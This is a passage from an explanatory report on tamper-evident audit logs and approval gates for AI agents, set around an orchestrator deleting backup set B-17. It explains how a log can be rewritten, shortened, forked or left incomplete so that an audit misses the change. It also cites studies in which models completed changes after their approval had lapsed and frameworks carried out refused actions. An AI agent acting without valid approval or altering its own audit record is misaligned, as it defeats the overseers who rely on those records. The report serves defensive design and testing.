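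| e_3: Storage service reports B-17 deleted | 8d55 | 8d55, but should now be e603 | e603 |

If the engineer changes only the text of e_2, it no longer matches its hash, c204. If he replaces that hash with 71be, verification fails at e_3 instead, because its stored hash was computed from c204. But if he also recomputes h_3, as in the last column, the whole chain verifies. Anyone who can write to the entire log can do the same, since the calculation needs no secret.

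Removing entries from the end of the log is even easier. If the engineer deletes e_3, the other two entries still verify, and the log ends with a refusal, which makes B-17 look safe. Only someone who had kept the old value 8d55 could tell that anything was missing.

Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 synthetic events, leaving the later hashes unchanged. The hash chain alone exposed the changes at nine positions. It missed changes to the final entry because there was no later entry to reveal them. These results follow from the chain's formula and are little evidence of how often an intruder in a real system would leave the later hashes unchanged.

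Chains can also raise false alarms. Two programs may write the same data with the fields in a different order and get different hashes, so designers prescribe one exact way of turning an entry into bytes. The open-source logging library *waxseal* was partly a response to another failure. A production system had added fields to its hash calculation without marking the new version, and every old entry then failed verification. The library labels each entry with the format used to hash it. If a verifier doesn't know the format, it reports the entry as unverifiable rather than altered.

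### Signatures and disappearing keys

A digital signature makes rebuilding harder. The recorder signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The engineer in the example would need the private key to make his false approval pass that check. But the key is usually stored on the machine that writes the log, so someone who takes over that machine can rewrite old entries and sign them again.

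Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, found a way to protect the entries written before such a takeover. (The journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, followed in 1999.) The logging machine and a separate trusted machine begin with the same secret key, A_0. For each entry *j*, the logging machine does three things:

1. It adds the entry to the hash chain.
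2. It uses the current key, A_j, to compute a code that authenticates the chain up to that point.
3. It computes the next key, A_(j+1) = H(A_j), and destroys A_j.

An intruder who breaks in after entry *t* finds only the key A_(t+1). Since the hash can't be reversed, he can't recover the earlier keys and so can't forge the earlier entries. The trusted machine has A_0, so it can compute every later key and check the whole log.

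Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an intruder who takes over the logging machine can make it write whatever he wants from then on. He can also delete old entries, and the trusted machine will discover this only when the two machines are next in contact. The method also requires old keys to be permanently erased. Schneier and Kelsey assume that the logging machine can do this, but *waxseal*, which uses the same idea, is written in a language that cannot guarantee it, according to its documentation. An operator who runs the software and secretly keeps every key could still rewrite the entire log.

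### Checkpoints, custody and write-once storage

The simplest defense against a rebuilt or shortened chain is to give someone else a copy of the latest hash, called a *checkpoint*. If an auditor received 8d55 at 9:00, the engineer cannot later present a chain in which the third hash is e603, or a log that stops at the second entry. A checkpoint reveals nothing about the entries, so even an outsider can hold it. It doesn't protect entries written after it, so if the next checkpoint was due at 10:00, an intruder at 9:50 could still rewrite fifty minutes of history.

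Operators can send a checkpoint hash to several places. A timestamping service returns a signed statement that the hash existed at a certain time. A transparency log, run by another organization, adds the hash to a public list. A public blockchain does much the same, but no single organization runs it. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is worth its cost only when organizations in a dispute have not agreed beforehand on a party to trust. At one checkpoint per hundred events, they project that recording 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Both figures depend on the fees they assumed. An administrator who answers only to her own company could send the hash to a colleague in another department.

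A checkpoint proves that someone changed the log, but the original entries may be lost unless someone else holds a second copy. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft standard for agent logs, recommends keeping one searchable copy for daily work and a separate append-only copy, ideally run by someone other than the agent's operator, with a program comparing the two every hour or every day. The separate copy also matters for operator authority, because the record covers the administrator's own decisions. If she alone controls the record, she cannot use it to clear herself when someone accuses her of approving the deletion. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly argues that when a company keeps an append-only log inside its own systems, the log may provide evidence of tampering, but others still have to trust the company.

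Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. Preventing it requires storage that can physically be written only once, such as a recordable disc or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Cloud providers now offer a software equivalent that blocks deletion of a file before a set date, but this protection depends on the provider and on who may change the settings. The record is therefore more accurately described as *tamper-evident*, meaning that an alteration can be detected, than as "tamper-proof".

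### Merkle trees

An auditor checking one entry against a hash chain needs all the later entries, or at least their hashes. With a million entries this is slow, and it may expose a lot of information unrelated to B-17.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d, the recorder computes H(a ‖ b) and H(c ‖ d), then hashes those two results together to get a single value, the root. To prove that the second entry is in the tree, the recorder supplies the entry and two hashes, a and H(c ‖ d). The auditor hashes the entry to get b, computes H(a ‖ b), hashes that together with H(c ‖ d), and compares the result with the root she already holds.

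Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. For a log of about a million entries (2^20 = 1,048,576), the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

*NovaFabric* (2026) credits Haber and Stornetta with the idea of linking hashes to prove when a document existed. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) developed trees that can prove that an entry is in a growing log, and that an older version of the log is the unchanged beginning of a newer one. *Right to History* (2026) cites their demonstration that a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only 3 KB. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) brought such trees into wide use, in public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

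Public logs also help expose an operator who keeps two versions of the record. He could show the administrator a log in which she refused the deletion of B-17, and show the auditor another in which she approved it. Each log would verify on its own. The administrator and auditor would discover the fraud only by comparing roots or by checking both logs against the same outside checkpoint. In the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, comparison with an outside checkpoint exposed all ten forked logs, while the chain and the tree exposed none.

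### The Agent Audit Trail format

Sharif's draft puts several of these parts into one format. It is an individual proposal published through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and has no official standing yet. Every entry must have twelve fields:

| Fields | Content |
|---|---|
| `record_id`, `parent_record_id` | Identifiers of this entry and the one before it |
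| `timestamp` | Time of the event |
| `agent_id`, `agent_version` | The agent and its software version |
| `session_id` | The piece of work that the entry belongs to |
| `action_type`, `action_detail` | For example a tool call, with the tool's name and a hash of its parameters |
| `outcome` | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated |
| `trust_level` | How thoroughly the agent's identity has been verified, from L0 to L4 |
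| `record_phase` | Whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action |
| `prev_hash` | SHA-256 hash of the previous entry |

An auditor can use the `record_phase` field to tell whether the system logged a decision before or after acting. The field's value is only the recorder's claim unless an outside timestamp supports it. Signatures, outside timestamps and the reasons for a refusal are optional.

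The draft's mandatory fields don't include the policy version or the person for whom the agent acts, so an entry about B-17 could comply without showing whose authority the orchestrator was using. An optional field can name the policy. In Sharif's example of a £500 payment, the approval entry contains the policy, an estimated cost and a hash of the model's reasoning, but no hash of the payment's parameters. The later payment entry contains that hash and refers back to the approval, but the approval wasn't tied to a particular recipient.

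A session starts with an opening entry and should end with a closing entry that contains the number of entries and a combined hash. This makes missing entries at the end noticeable, but a crash also leaves a session without a closing entry. Under the draft, monitoring systems are to add a closing entry marked as crash recovery, which could make an intruder's deletion look like the result of a crash. Each session also starts a new chain, so deleting an entire session breaks no other chain. Sharif recommends storing the combined hashes in a separate append-only system, which seems closer to necessary than optional given these weaknesses.

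### Actions that were never logged

Suppose the orchestrator deleted both B-16 and B-17 and wrote no entry for B-16. The log's hashes, signatures and checkpoints would all still be correct, because they cover only what the recorder received. Auditors would say that the log has integrity but not completeness.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a better check of the same log cannot reveal whether it omits an unapproved action. In one possible history, the orchestrator deleted only B-17, with approval. In another, it also deleted B-16 without approval and left that deletion out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who has only the log must reach the same verdict. She would be wrong about the second history if she confirmed that every deletion had approval, and wrong about the first if she denied it, so she can only soundly conclude that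 the log cannot settle whether every deletion was approved.

She needs another record that the orchestrator doesn't write, such as the storage service's list of deletions, and she has to check each record against the other. A deletion in the service's list without an entry in the log suggests that commands can bypass the recorder. A log entry without a matching deletion may mean that the command failed or that the log is wrong.

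Experiments with real agent software support this. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks, and in all of them the program that ran the agent was the only writer of the record. Readers of such records identified what had gone wrong in up to nine runs out of ten, but the best of them noticed only half of the researchers' alterations. Zhao also cites this work's finding that a hash chain the program kept over its own log flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the program flagged all 28. The chain missed them because the program had computed it over the false record.

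A second record can reveal a discrepancy but not always its cause. In Zhao's hypothetical teaching example, an agent's signed log shows three emails while the mail server shows four. The fourth might have come from the agent or from a person using the same account. An orchestrator should therefore have its own account at the storage service, and each request should include the number of its log entry.

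An auditor who finds a deletion of B-17 but no approval can conclude that nobody approved it only if the approval records for that period are complete. Zhao's proofs also assume that the independent writer is accurate and outside the control of the people being audited, so a gateway run by the same team as the orchestrator may not qualify.

Some omissions happen because a disk is full or a connection is lost. The *waxseal* library counts failed writes and distinguishes a count of zero from no count at all. But its add-ons for coding agents never block the agent's work, so a command runs even if the write fails. This isn't audit-first, though it may suit a developer who mainly wants a history of her own agent.

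### Complete mediation

To make omissions impossible, the designer has to close every route to the outside world except the one through the recorder. Security engineers call this *complete mediation*. For B-17, only a gateway, not the orchestrator, would have the password for the storage service, and the gateway would write the log entry before passing on the request. The network would block connections from the orchestrator to anything except the gateway, and the storage service would reject requests from anywhere else.

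*aiAuthZ* (2026) follows this approach by moving keys and policy out of the agent's environment. Outsiders still have to trust whoever runs the gateway. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running it on hardware that can prove which version of a program is loaded, so outsiders can check that nobody has replaced the gateway software. They leave this for future work, and their present system does not guarantee a complete record.

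A gateway can also record too little because it logs a command but not the separate operations the command triggers. Suppose the orchestrator proposes the command "run cleanup.sh", the administrator approves it, and the script deletes every backup set older than ninety days. The log contains one command, one approval and one result, even if the script deleted forty sets. Storing the script's text helps, but the text may not mention B-17, because which sets are old enough to delete depends on what was on the disk that evening. Sharma and Shah describe the same problem with the request "investigate the failed deployment", which can lead to file reads, new processes, network connections and changes to settings.

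One remedy is to record agent actions in the operating system, where a script's effects are harder to hide. *Right to History* proposes doing this with a Merkle log. But the entries are very numerous, and they show that a process removed certain files without showing that those files were the only good copy of a customer's data.

For backups, the storage service's interface is probably the better place for a gateway. The gateway would receive forty separate requests there, each naming a backup set, and could link them all to the approved script. This approach doesn't work for every program. A script that calculates something on the orchestrator's own machine and sends out one request may need only one entry. Another might send a single request that starts a long job on a remote server, and the gateway would not record what that job then does.

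### Secrets, personal data and unread logs

A log that records the exact arguments of every command will eventually contain a password, a customer's name or the text of a private message. Removing this information is difficult because the log is append-only and has copies elsewhere.

*waxseal* removes the secrets it can detect before it hashes and stores an entry, but a password in an unusual format may remain in the log. Fatouros and colleagues store references to sensitive evidence instead of copies where they can. Each reference should include a hash of the evidence, since otherwise someone could change the evidence later without anybody noticing.

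Sharif goes further and forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log, so tool parameters appear only as a hash. An investigator would see that the orchestrator called the deletion tool, but wouldn't learn that it named B-17 unless the parameters survive in another system. The hash doesn't always keep the parameters private, either. If a company numbers its backup sets from B-1 to B-99, anyone can hash the 99 possible commands and see which one matches. The draft's claim that nobody can reverse such a hash to recover the data is true only when the data is hard to guess. Adding a long random value to the data before hashing would prevent this kind of guessing, as long as the value stays secret.

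Companies may have to keep logs for a minimum period and also delete personal data on request. In the Agent Audit Trail format, a *tombstone* replaces the deleted entry. The tombstone doesn't match the hash stored in the next entry, so it must include the original entry's hash, and the verifier accepts the break. But the chain doesn't protect the tombstone's text, and the original signature doesn't match it. Someone with access to the log could presumably replace an embarrassing entry with a tombstone and call it a privacy request.

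Encryption offers a cleaner solution. The log holds only hashes and basic facts about each action, while the sensitive content is encrypted and stored elsewhere. The operator can erase the content by destroying the encrypted data or its key, and the chain still verifies. *aiAuthZ* records the erasure as a new entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so deleting only the event's key is not enough, because anyone with the batch key can compute that key again. They also leave open whether destroying keys counts as deletion under European privacy law, which may depend on the country and on what the remaining data reveals.

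The same arrangement allows partial disclosure. An auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand can receive the keys to those three and read no others, unless a court orders the operator to hand over the batch key.

The record may also show how many requests an administrator approved, how quickly, at what hours and with what results. This is useful after an accident, but a manager could use the same data to rank staff by speed, and administrators who know this may start approving faster. Sharif recommends recording a pseudonym or role instead of the operator's name. This limits casual snooping, but if five people share the role "night-shift administrator", it does not identify which of them has to answer for B-17. A separate list linking pseudonyms to names, accessible only for a formal investigation, seems a fair compromise. Zhao advises that the second record, too, should keep only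 the fields the audit needs, with limits on access and storage time.

The log takes up little space. Sharif estimates that an agent that writes 10,000 entries a day needs about 10 to 20 MB for them. But at five seconds per entry, a person would need almost fourteen hours to read one day's log, so programs will have to do most of the checking. They can verify the chain, compare the log with the storage service's list and look for deletions without approvals. The administrator then reads the exceptions they find, which will include only the kinds that somebody thought to search for.

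## How an approval is tied to one exact action

A complete, unaltered log can still leave doubt about what somebody approved. The approval for Sharif's £500 payment, for example, named no recipient. An approval protects B-17 only if some rule sends the command to the administrator, her approval covers the exact command that runs, and the software acts on her answer.

### Sorting commands by consequence

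Fatouros and colleagues, who designed their runtime for security teams at financial firms, sort its actions into three tiers:

| Tier | Kinds of action | What the action needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reversible lookups, summaries and searches | Nothing, so the system acts alone |
| 2 | Medium impact, reversible containment, drafts of notices to regulators | An analyst's countersignature |
| 3 | Severe, hard to reverse, legally binding or affecting customers | Explicit approval by a named person, with a recorded justification |

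The choice of tier depends on the type of action, its severity, the system's confidence and how easy the action is to reverse. In the worked example, the system suspects that an email requesting a transfer of €184,000 impersonates a client. It recommends holding the payment, with medium severity and a confidence of 0.71. This puts the case in tier 2, and the work stops until an analyst countersigns.

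Five commands that an orchestrator might propose while clearing a disk could fall into these tiers as follows:

| Command | Likely tier | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| List the largest directories | 1 | Directory names may reveal customers or secret projects |
| Delete temporary files older than a week | 1 or 2 | Nobody can restore them, but hardly anyone would want to |
| Move B-17 to slower storage | 2 | Restoring from it in an emergency would take much longer |
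| Delete B-17 | 3 | With a verified second copy, tier 2 might be enough |
| Keep backups for 30 days instead of 90 | 3 | An administrator can change the setting back, but not recover the backups it has removed |

The criteria can conflict. Deleting temporary files is irreversible but trivial. The new retention period is a setting that can be reversed, but it could destroy sixty days of backups overnight. A rule based only on the word "delete" would flag the temporary files and miss the retention change.

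The right tier for B-17 depends on whether a good second copy exists, which the command itself doesn't show. If the orchestrator wrongly reports that one exists, the command gets less of the checking that might have caught the mistake. The confidence score has the same problem, because a system that is confident but wrong will ask for less help. In the design by Fatouros and colleagues, the main agent chooses the tier. It seems safer for ordinary code to set a minimum tier for each kind of command, which the agent may raise but not lower.

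Fatouros and colleagues plan to compare the agent's choices with a labelled set of test cases but have not yet done so. A good score would show that the agent agrees with whoever labelled the cases, but it would not establish whether deleting a backup when a second copy exists belongs in tier 2 or tier 3.

### What an approval has to cover

Once a command reaches the administrator, her approval should specify at least six things:

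| Part of the approval | For B-17 | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arguments | Delete backup set B-17 on this storage system | "Clean up old backups" also removes B-18 |
| Scope | This agent, for this task | Another agent uses the approval for its own work |
| Version | The contents of B-17 and the policy in force when she decided | Someone adds new files to B-17 after her review |
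| Conditions | The second copy passes its checksum | The second copy fails before the deletion |
| Expiry | Valid until 18:00 today | The orchestrator resumes after the weekend and acts on Friday's answer |
| Single use | One deletion | Someone reuses the name B-17, and a second run deletes the new set |

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected seventeen published security advisories about approvals that went wrong in three agent products (OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code). In twelve, nothing had changed since the approval, but the product did something the approval did not cover. For example, one product displayed a command without some of its arguments, then ran it with them. In the other five, the product still accepted an approval after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting a script that the user had approved running. Thirteen of the advisories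 concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro does not use the collection to estimate how common such faults are.

*Agenra* (2026), a language for controlling what agents may do, uses a permit to enforce exact arguments and single use. The permit contains the operation and its arguments in order, and the software rejects any call that differs. The software uses up the permit before it starts the tool, so another attempt after a failure needs a new permit.

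Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, place the check in an adapter, a small program that alone holds the password for the outside service. The adapter acts only if four conditions hold:

1. The work has passed through the required approval gate on the path that it actually took.
2. The decision used the policy version and the state of the log that the system fixed at the start of the transaction.
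3. The item about to be used has the same hash as the item approved.
4. If the decision came from an earlier case or an automatic rule, it has passed further checks.

The third condition also covers edits. If the administrator changes the proposed command before approving it, the record holds hashes of the old version, her change and the new version, and only the new version may run. Any later change voids the approval.

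Under the fourth condition, the system may reuse a past decision only if the policy is the same, the relevant facts match and the earlier reviewer's credentials still meet the requirements. It must then write a new approval record that links to the original. Last week's approval to delete B-16 would not qualify for B-17, because the backup set is different.

When a call fails, the adapter retries it with an idempotency key computed from the approval record, so one approval can cover several attempts at a single deletion. This is more convenient than *Agenra*'s rule for failed calls, as long as the storage service honours the key.

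Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their design by reconstructing approval records from 271,035 traces of code review, translation and writing assistance. They did not compare it with an approval system in use, so the test shows that such records are feasible but not that they prevent more mistakes.

A gate can also fail when the decision isn't saved. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record from the makers of a web publishing system, describes this fault in their agent software. If saving an approval failed, the program logged a warning and carried on, so it could run a destructive command with no record of who had approved it. The program already treated a missing record of the command's execution as an error. The developers decided to make the approval record fail closed too, so the command does not run if that record is missing.

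Someone outside the company may also need proof of an approval. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft rather than a standard, proposes a receipt that a person signs for one exact action after verifying their identity. An auditor could then check who approved the deletion of B-17 without relying on the orchestrator's log.

### How an approval goes stale

Suppose the administrator sees at 14:00 that a second copy of B-17, stored at another site, has passed its checksum. She approves the deletion at 14:05, but the orchestrator is busy with other work. At 14:20 the disk at the other site fails. At 14:30 the executor deletes B-17, which is now the last good copy.

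The command at 14:30 was exactly the one she had approved. B-17 had not changed, the approval had not expired and nobody had withdrawn it. But she had relied on there being a second copy, and that copy no longer existed. Santos-Grueiro calls a fact that an approval relies on a *premise*. LogAct's voters face the same problem. Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to check the premise in the same indivisible step that makes the change permanent.

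In one test, an approval service and a ticket service had different owners, and the system checked the current state of both before it changed a ticket. This check stopped changes whose approval had already lapsed, but it stopped none of the changes whose approval lapsed between the check and the write.

When two services cannot act in one step, Santos-Grueiro uses a short-lived reservation. The approval service checks that the approval and its premises are still valid, then issues a reservation for the exact action. The reservation names the policy version and the version of the item to be changed, has an expiry time and contains a number that the other service accepts only once. If the reservation lasts for a time τ, and each machine's clock is within ε of a common time, the change can happen no later than

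τ + 2ε

after the approval service issued the reservation. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that is 10.002 seconds.

For B-17, the check at 14:30 would have found the failed disk, and the approval service would not have issued a reservation. A disk that failed during the ten seconds after a successful check could still cause the loss, so the reservation would have cut the period of risk from twenty-five minutes to about ten seconds. The reservation also lets the deletion go ahead if the administrator withdraws her approval during those ten seconds.

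A check can also fail more subtly, by combining parts of two different approvals. Suppose the administrator approves the deletion on Monday because disk X holds a second copy. Disk X then fails, a colleague makes a new copy on disk Y, and the administrator gives a second approval on Tuesday that relies on disk Y. An hour later she withdraws it because she hears that disk Y is unreliable. If the software checks separately whether any approval is still live and whether any named copy is still good, Monday's approval passes the first check and the copy on disk Y passes the second. The software then allows the deletion, even though no live approval relies on disk Y. Santos-Grueiro's rule prevents this by requiring a single approval to satisfy every condition. He found this fault only in cases he had constructed, not in the published advisories.

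Relying on the model to detect that an approval no longer holds works poorly. Santos-Grueiro gave five models eighteen tasks and told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. He then withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions partway through. The table shows how often each model completed the task without valid authority.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking the status |
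|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused the other requests.)

The model could not have discovered some of the changes in the first column. But even when its ordinary reading tools would have revealed the change, every model went ahead in more than half of the runs. The status tool made a large difference only for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it in 34 of 36 runs, while the other models often did not use it. The tasks were synthetic, so the percentages may not carry over to real work, but they are a good reason to put the check in the service that makes the change.

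Common agent software often lacks that check. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, can pause for an approval and then run the approved call without rechecking external conditions. When Santos-Grueiro changed those conditions during the pause, LangChain carried out all 28 writes that reached the approval step. In matching runs, the check he added refused all 28. In another test, he did not change the conditions himself. Instead, each of the five models requested two writes together, and the first changed the record that the second write's approval depended on. LangChain ran the second write every time.

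A check can also depend on too much. In one test, Santos-Grueiro tied approvals to the version of a whole ticket, and the system refused harmless changes because someone had edited a field the agent had never read. An approval for B-17 that depended on the state of the entire storage system would lapse whenever anyone saved a file. The administrator would have to keep approving the same deletion and might stop reading the requests. The approval should therefore depend only on the facts that mattered to her decision, here the contents of B-17 and the state of its second copy.

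### Refused work must stop and approved work must finish

Even a current approval for one exact action can have no effect. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software carries out reviewers' decisions, but did not examine whether those decisions are good.

*Refusal safety* requires that no refused action take effect after the decision, even if the system later reverses it. *Authorization completeness* is a separate requirement that every approved action finish within a set number of steps, as long as it is still possible and authorized and its conditions still hold.

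Let A be the set of actions that the latest decision approves, and let "done" be the set of actions that the evidence shows to be complete. The pending work is then

P = A \ done,

that is, everything approved but not yet done. If the administrator approves deleting B-12 and refuses to delete B-17, then P contains only B-12. The system passes if B-12 disappears in time and B-17 stays.

Deng and colleagues tested two baseline systems on 100 approved and 100 refused actions. The system that did nothing had perfect refusal safety but completed none of the approved actions. The system that did everything had perfect completeness but also carried out all the refused actions.

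Deng and colleagues therefore tested in pairs of runs. Both runs began from the same saved state with the same proposed action, which the person approved in one and refused in the other. The researchers checked the result in the application's own data, not with a language model. When an approved action was missing, they carried it out on a copy of the data to confirm that it had been possible.

Completeness matters because an approved action can be protective. An unfinished deletion does no harm to B-17, but if the administrator approved restoring B-17 from a failing disk and the orchestrator never did it, B-17 would be lost just as if it had been deleted.

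**Models.** The first test used 100 cases from a simulated online shop, with requests such as cancelling an order or changing an address:

| Model | Approved work completed | Refused work carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Total | 293 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

Zero observed failures in 100 refusals per model is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.7%. In 72 further refusals, the models faced pressure, such as an urgent request or an earlier approval in the conversation that no longer applied. No refused action went through, and the models still did the other work they were allowed to do.

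The seven unfinished cases had different causes. In one, GPT-6.1-Sol confused a customer's profile address with the address on an order. In another, it cancelled one order and then asked again about a second cancellation that the customer had already approved. In a third, it found a price difference and asked for confirmation, which seems reasonable, though Deng and colleagues still count the case as unfinished. In a longer series of 3,300 runs, all with approvals, 68 were unfinished, or about 2%.

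The more serious failures occurred in the frameworks, the software that runs the model's calls and manages pauses. Deng and colleagues used prepared calls in many of these tests so they could distinguish a call the framework lost from one the model never made.

CrewAI's *Human Feedback in Flows* describes an approval step that developers can add to a workflow. The step pauses the work, shows the output to a person, collects feedback and can choose the next step from the answer. Deng and colleagues found that version 1.15.37 saved the approval but sometimes failed to run the approved step. This happened when the workflow had paused where parallel branches meet or where it chooses between routes. CrewAI had saved the decision and the data but lost track of the step that was still waiting. In the tests, it failed to run 336 of 672 approved actions and correctly stopped all 672 refused ones.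 The 50% failure rate probably reflects how many of the tests contained such a pause, and most CrewAI workflows may never encounter the fault.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) carried out only one of two cancellations when a person approved both in one reply. This happened in all three shop tasks and with all three models. Both cancellations went ahead when the approvals came in separate messages, whether one after the other or at the same time. An administrator who ticked B-12 and B-13 on one screen could therefore find one of them still there, even though both approvals were on record.

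Agno, another framework, had the opposite problem in tests and carried out actions it should have stopped. In one banking test, a transfer was allowed only if a certain reserve remained in the account. Another payment reduced the balance before the transfer ran, but Agno still carried out the transfer in all four such runs with each model. The same fault destroyed B-17 when its second copy failed.

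In a second test, a new message withdrew the approved transfer and approved a different one. Agno carried out the old transfer before it processed the message, again in four runs with each model, and in some runs it also failed to make the new transfer. If the administrator wrote "keep B-17, delete B-12 instead", such a system would delete B-17 before processing her message. Once the old action has begun, a corrected approval is no longer enough, and she needs a way to stop the action.

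OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangGraph, a framework from the makers of LangChain, lost no approved work in the comparable runs. But Santos-Grueiro found that LangGraph keeps approvals valid without expiry or withdrawal, so it can act on one that has gone stale.

People use n8n to connect online services into automated workflows, many of which they publish for others to copy. Deng and colleagues selected 100 public workflows with an approval step and could fairly compare approval with refusal in 59 of them. Refusal stopped the protected action in 55 of those 59, but the action went ahead anyway in the other four.

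Three of these four workflows continued after the person responded, whichever button the person pressed, and sent a message to a customer, ordered a video or published a social media post. The fourth followed a separate branch after a refusal, but that branch set the status to "Approved". All four had a visible approval step, so an inspection that checked only for that step would have passed them.

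Four of 59 is 6.8%, with a 95% interval from 2.7% to 16.2%. Deng and colleagues chose workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, so this range does not estimate the rate for n8n workflows in general.

### Repairs and their limits

Changing "Approved" to "Pending" in the refusal branch of the fourth n8n workflow made the refusal effective. The other three workflows would need a step that checks the person's answer before the protected action.

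Deng and colleagues changed a copy of CrewAI so that it kept track of unfinished branches and returned to them after a pause. All 672 approved actions then finished. Because the researchers made both changes together, the test does not show whether one would have been enough.

They added a ledger of pending work to the models' prompt, listing what the person had approved and what was already complete. All three models then finished 150 of 150 approved runs. Without the ledger, GPT-6.1-Sol had finished 142 of 150 on the same tasks. That difference was not statistically significant. The 150 runs were five repetitions of thirty tasks, and the improvement came from only a few of those tasks. Simply restating the approved action helped GPT-6.1-Sol just as much, but Claude Haiku 5.5 still left six runs unfinished with that wording.

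The CrewAI result has a similar limit because its hundreds of runs came from only 42 proposed actions for 20 customers. Repeating them shows that the fault is reproducible, but not how often users meet it. Deng and colleagues also chose the shop cases because they looked risky, and the banking tests used somewhat different procedures for each model, so it would be unwise to rank the models by them. All of the actions took place in copies of test systems or with the outside services intercepted.

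The framework results apply only to particular versions. CrewAI's changelog lists a release that fixed several bugs in its human approval system, and a later release could introduce new ones. A team that relies on an approval gate would do well to repeat the paired test after each update, using a harmless action in place of the real one.

Each entry in a ledger of pending work should also include the approval's condition and expiry time, as described earlier. If the entry recorded only "B-17: approved, not done", the orchestrator would tend to finish the deletion even after the second copy had failed. If the condition no longer holds or the approval has expired, the orchestrator should remove the deletion from the pending work and ask the administrator again.

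## How often people and automatic checks catch dangerous commands

Asking the administrator again protects B-17 only if she notices what is wrong with the request. Approval fatigue and automation bias make this less likely. *Approval fatigue* sets in when people have to answer so many requests that they stop reading them closely. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can affect even the first request of the day, because the administrator may assume that the orchestrator checked whether anyone needs B-17 before proposing to delete it.

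*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files. Missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt gave too little information, for example by naming a script without listing what it would change. The reports cannot show how often review fails, because people rarely post about a prompt that saved their files. Measuring that requires planting a dangerous command and counting how many people approve it.

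### One dangerous prompt in a working session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes such an experiment. In auto mode, a classifier based on a language model decides whether Claude Code may run a command, so the user no longer has to approve each one. Anthropic wanted to know whether this was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts.

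It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behavior it measured. Approving the prompt never ran the dangerous command. The classifier then assessed the same commands.

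| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic gives the figures 143, 937, 800 and 6, and the others follow by subtraction. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. Fatigue could explain the testers' decline, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have answered faster from the start. Fatigue also can't be the whole problem, because even early in a session testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

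### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a command may run only if both the classifier and a person allow it. In this study, the two together would have blocked

137 + 800 + 6 = 943

commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone blocked 89.0%, so the person would have added six commands in more than a thousand.

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

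The rule for combining the two verdicts matters far more than those six commands. If the person could overrule every block, and decided as the testers did, only the 137 commands that both had blocked would stay blocked, or 13% of the total. The person would have allowed most of the commands the classifier blocked. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because someone who sees only a few blocked commands, each with a reason, should take more care than someone answering a fiftieth routine prompt. Anthropic's experiment did not test that arrangement.

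The study also did not test reviewers who had information the classifier lacked. An administrator who remembers that B-17 holds the only copy of a customer's records could catch a deletion that any classifier would label routine. The testers were working on unfamiliar code that they did not own, and they would have lost nothing if it broke.

There are other reasons to treat the 13.6% with caution. Anthropic designed the study, sells the product and benefits when customers let it run for longer. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, which may favor a classifier with explicit rules against such commands. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers and the classifier blocked harmless commands in the same sessions. Without those figures, a high catch rate could mean that a check blocks too many commands of every kind.

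### What happens in real use

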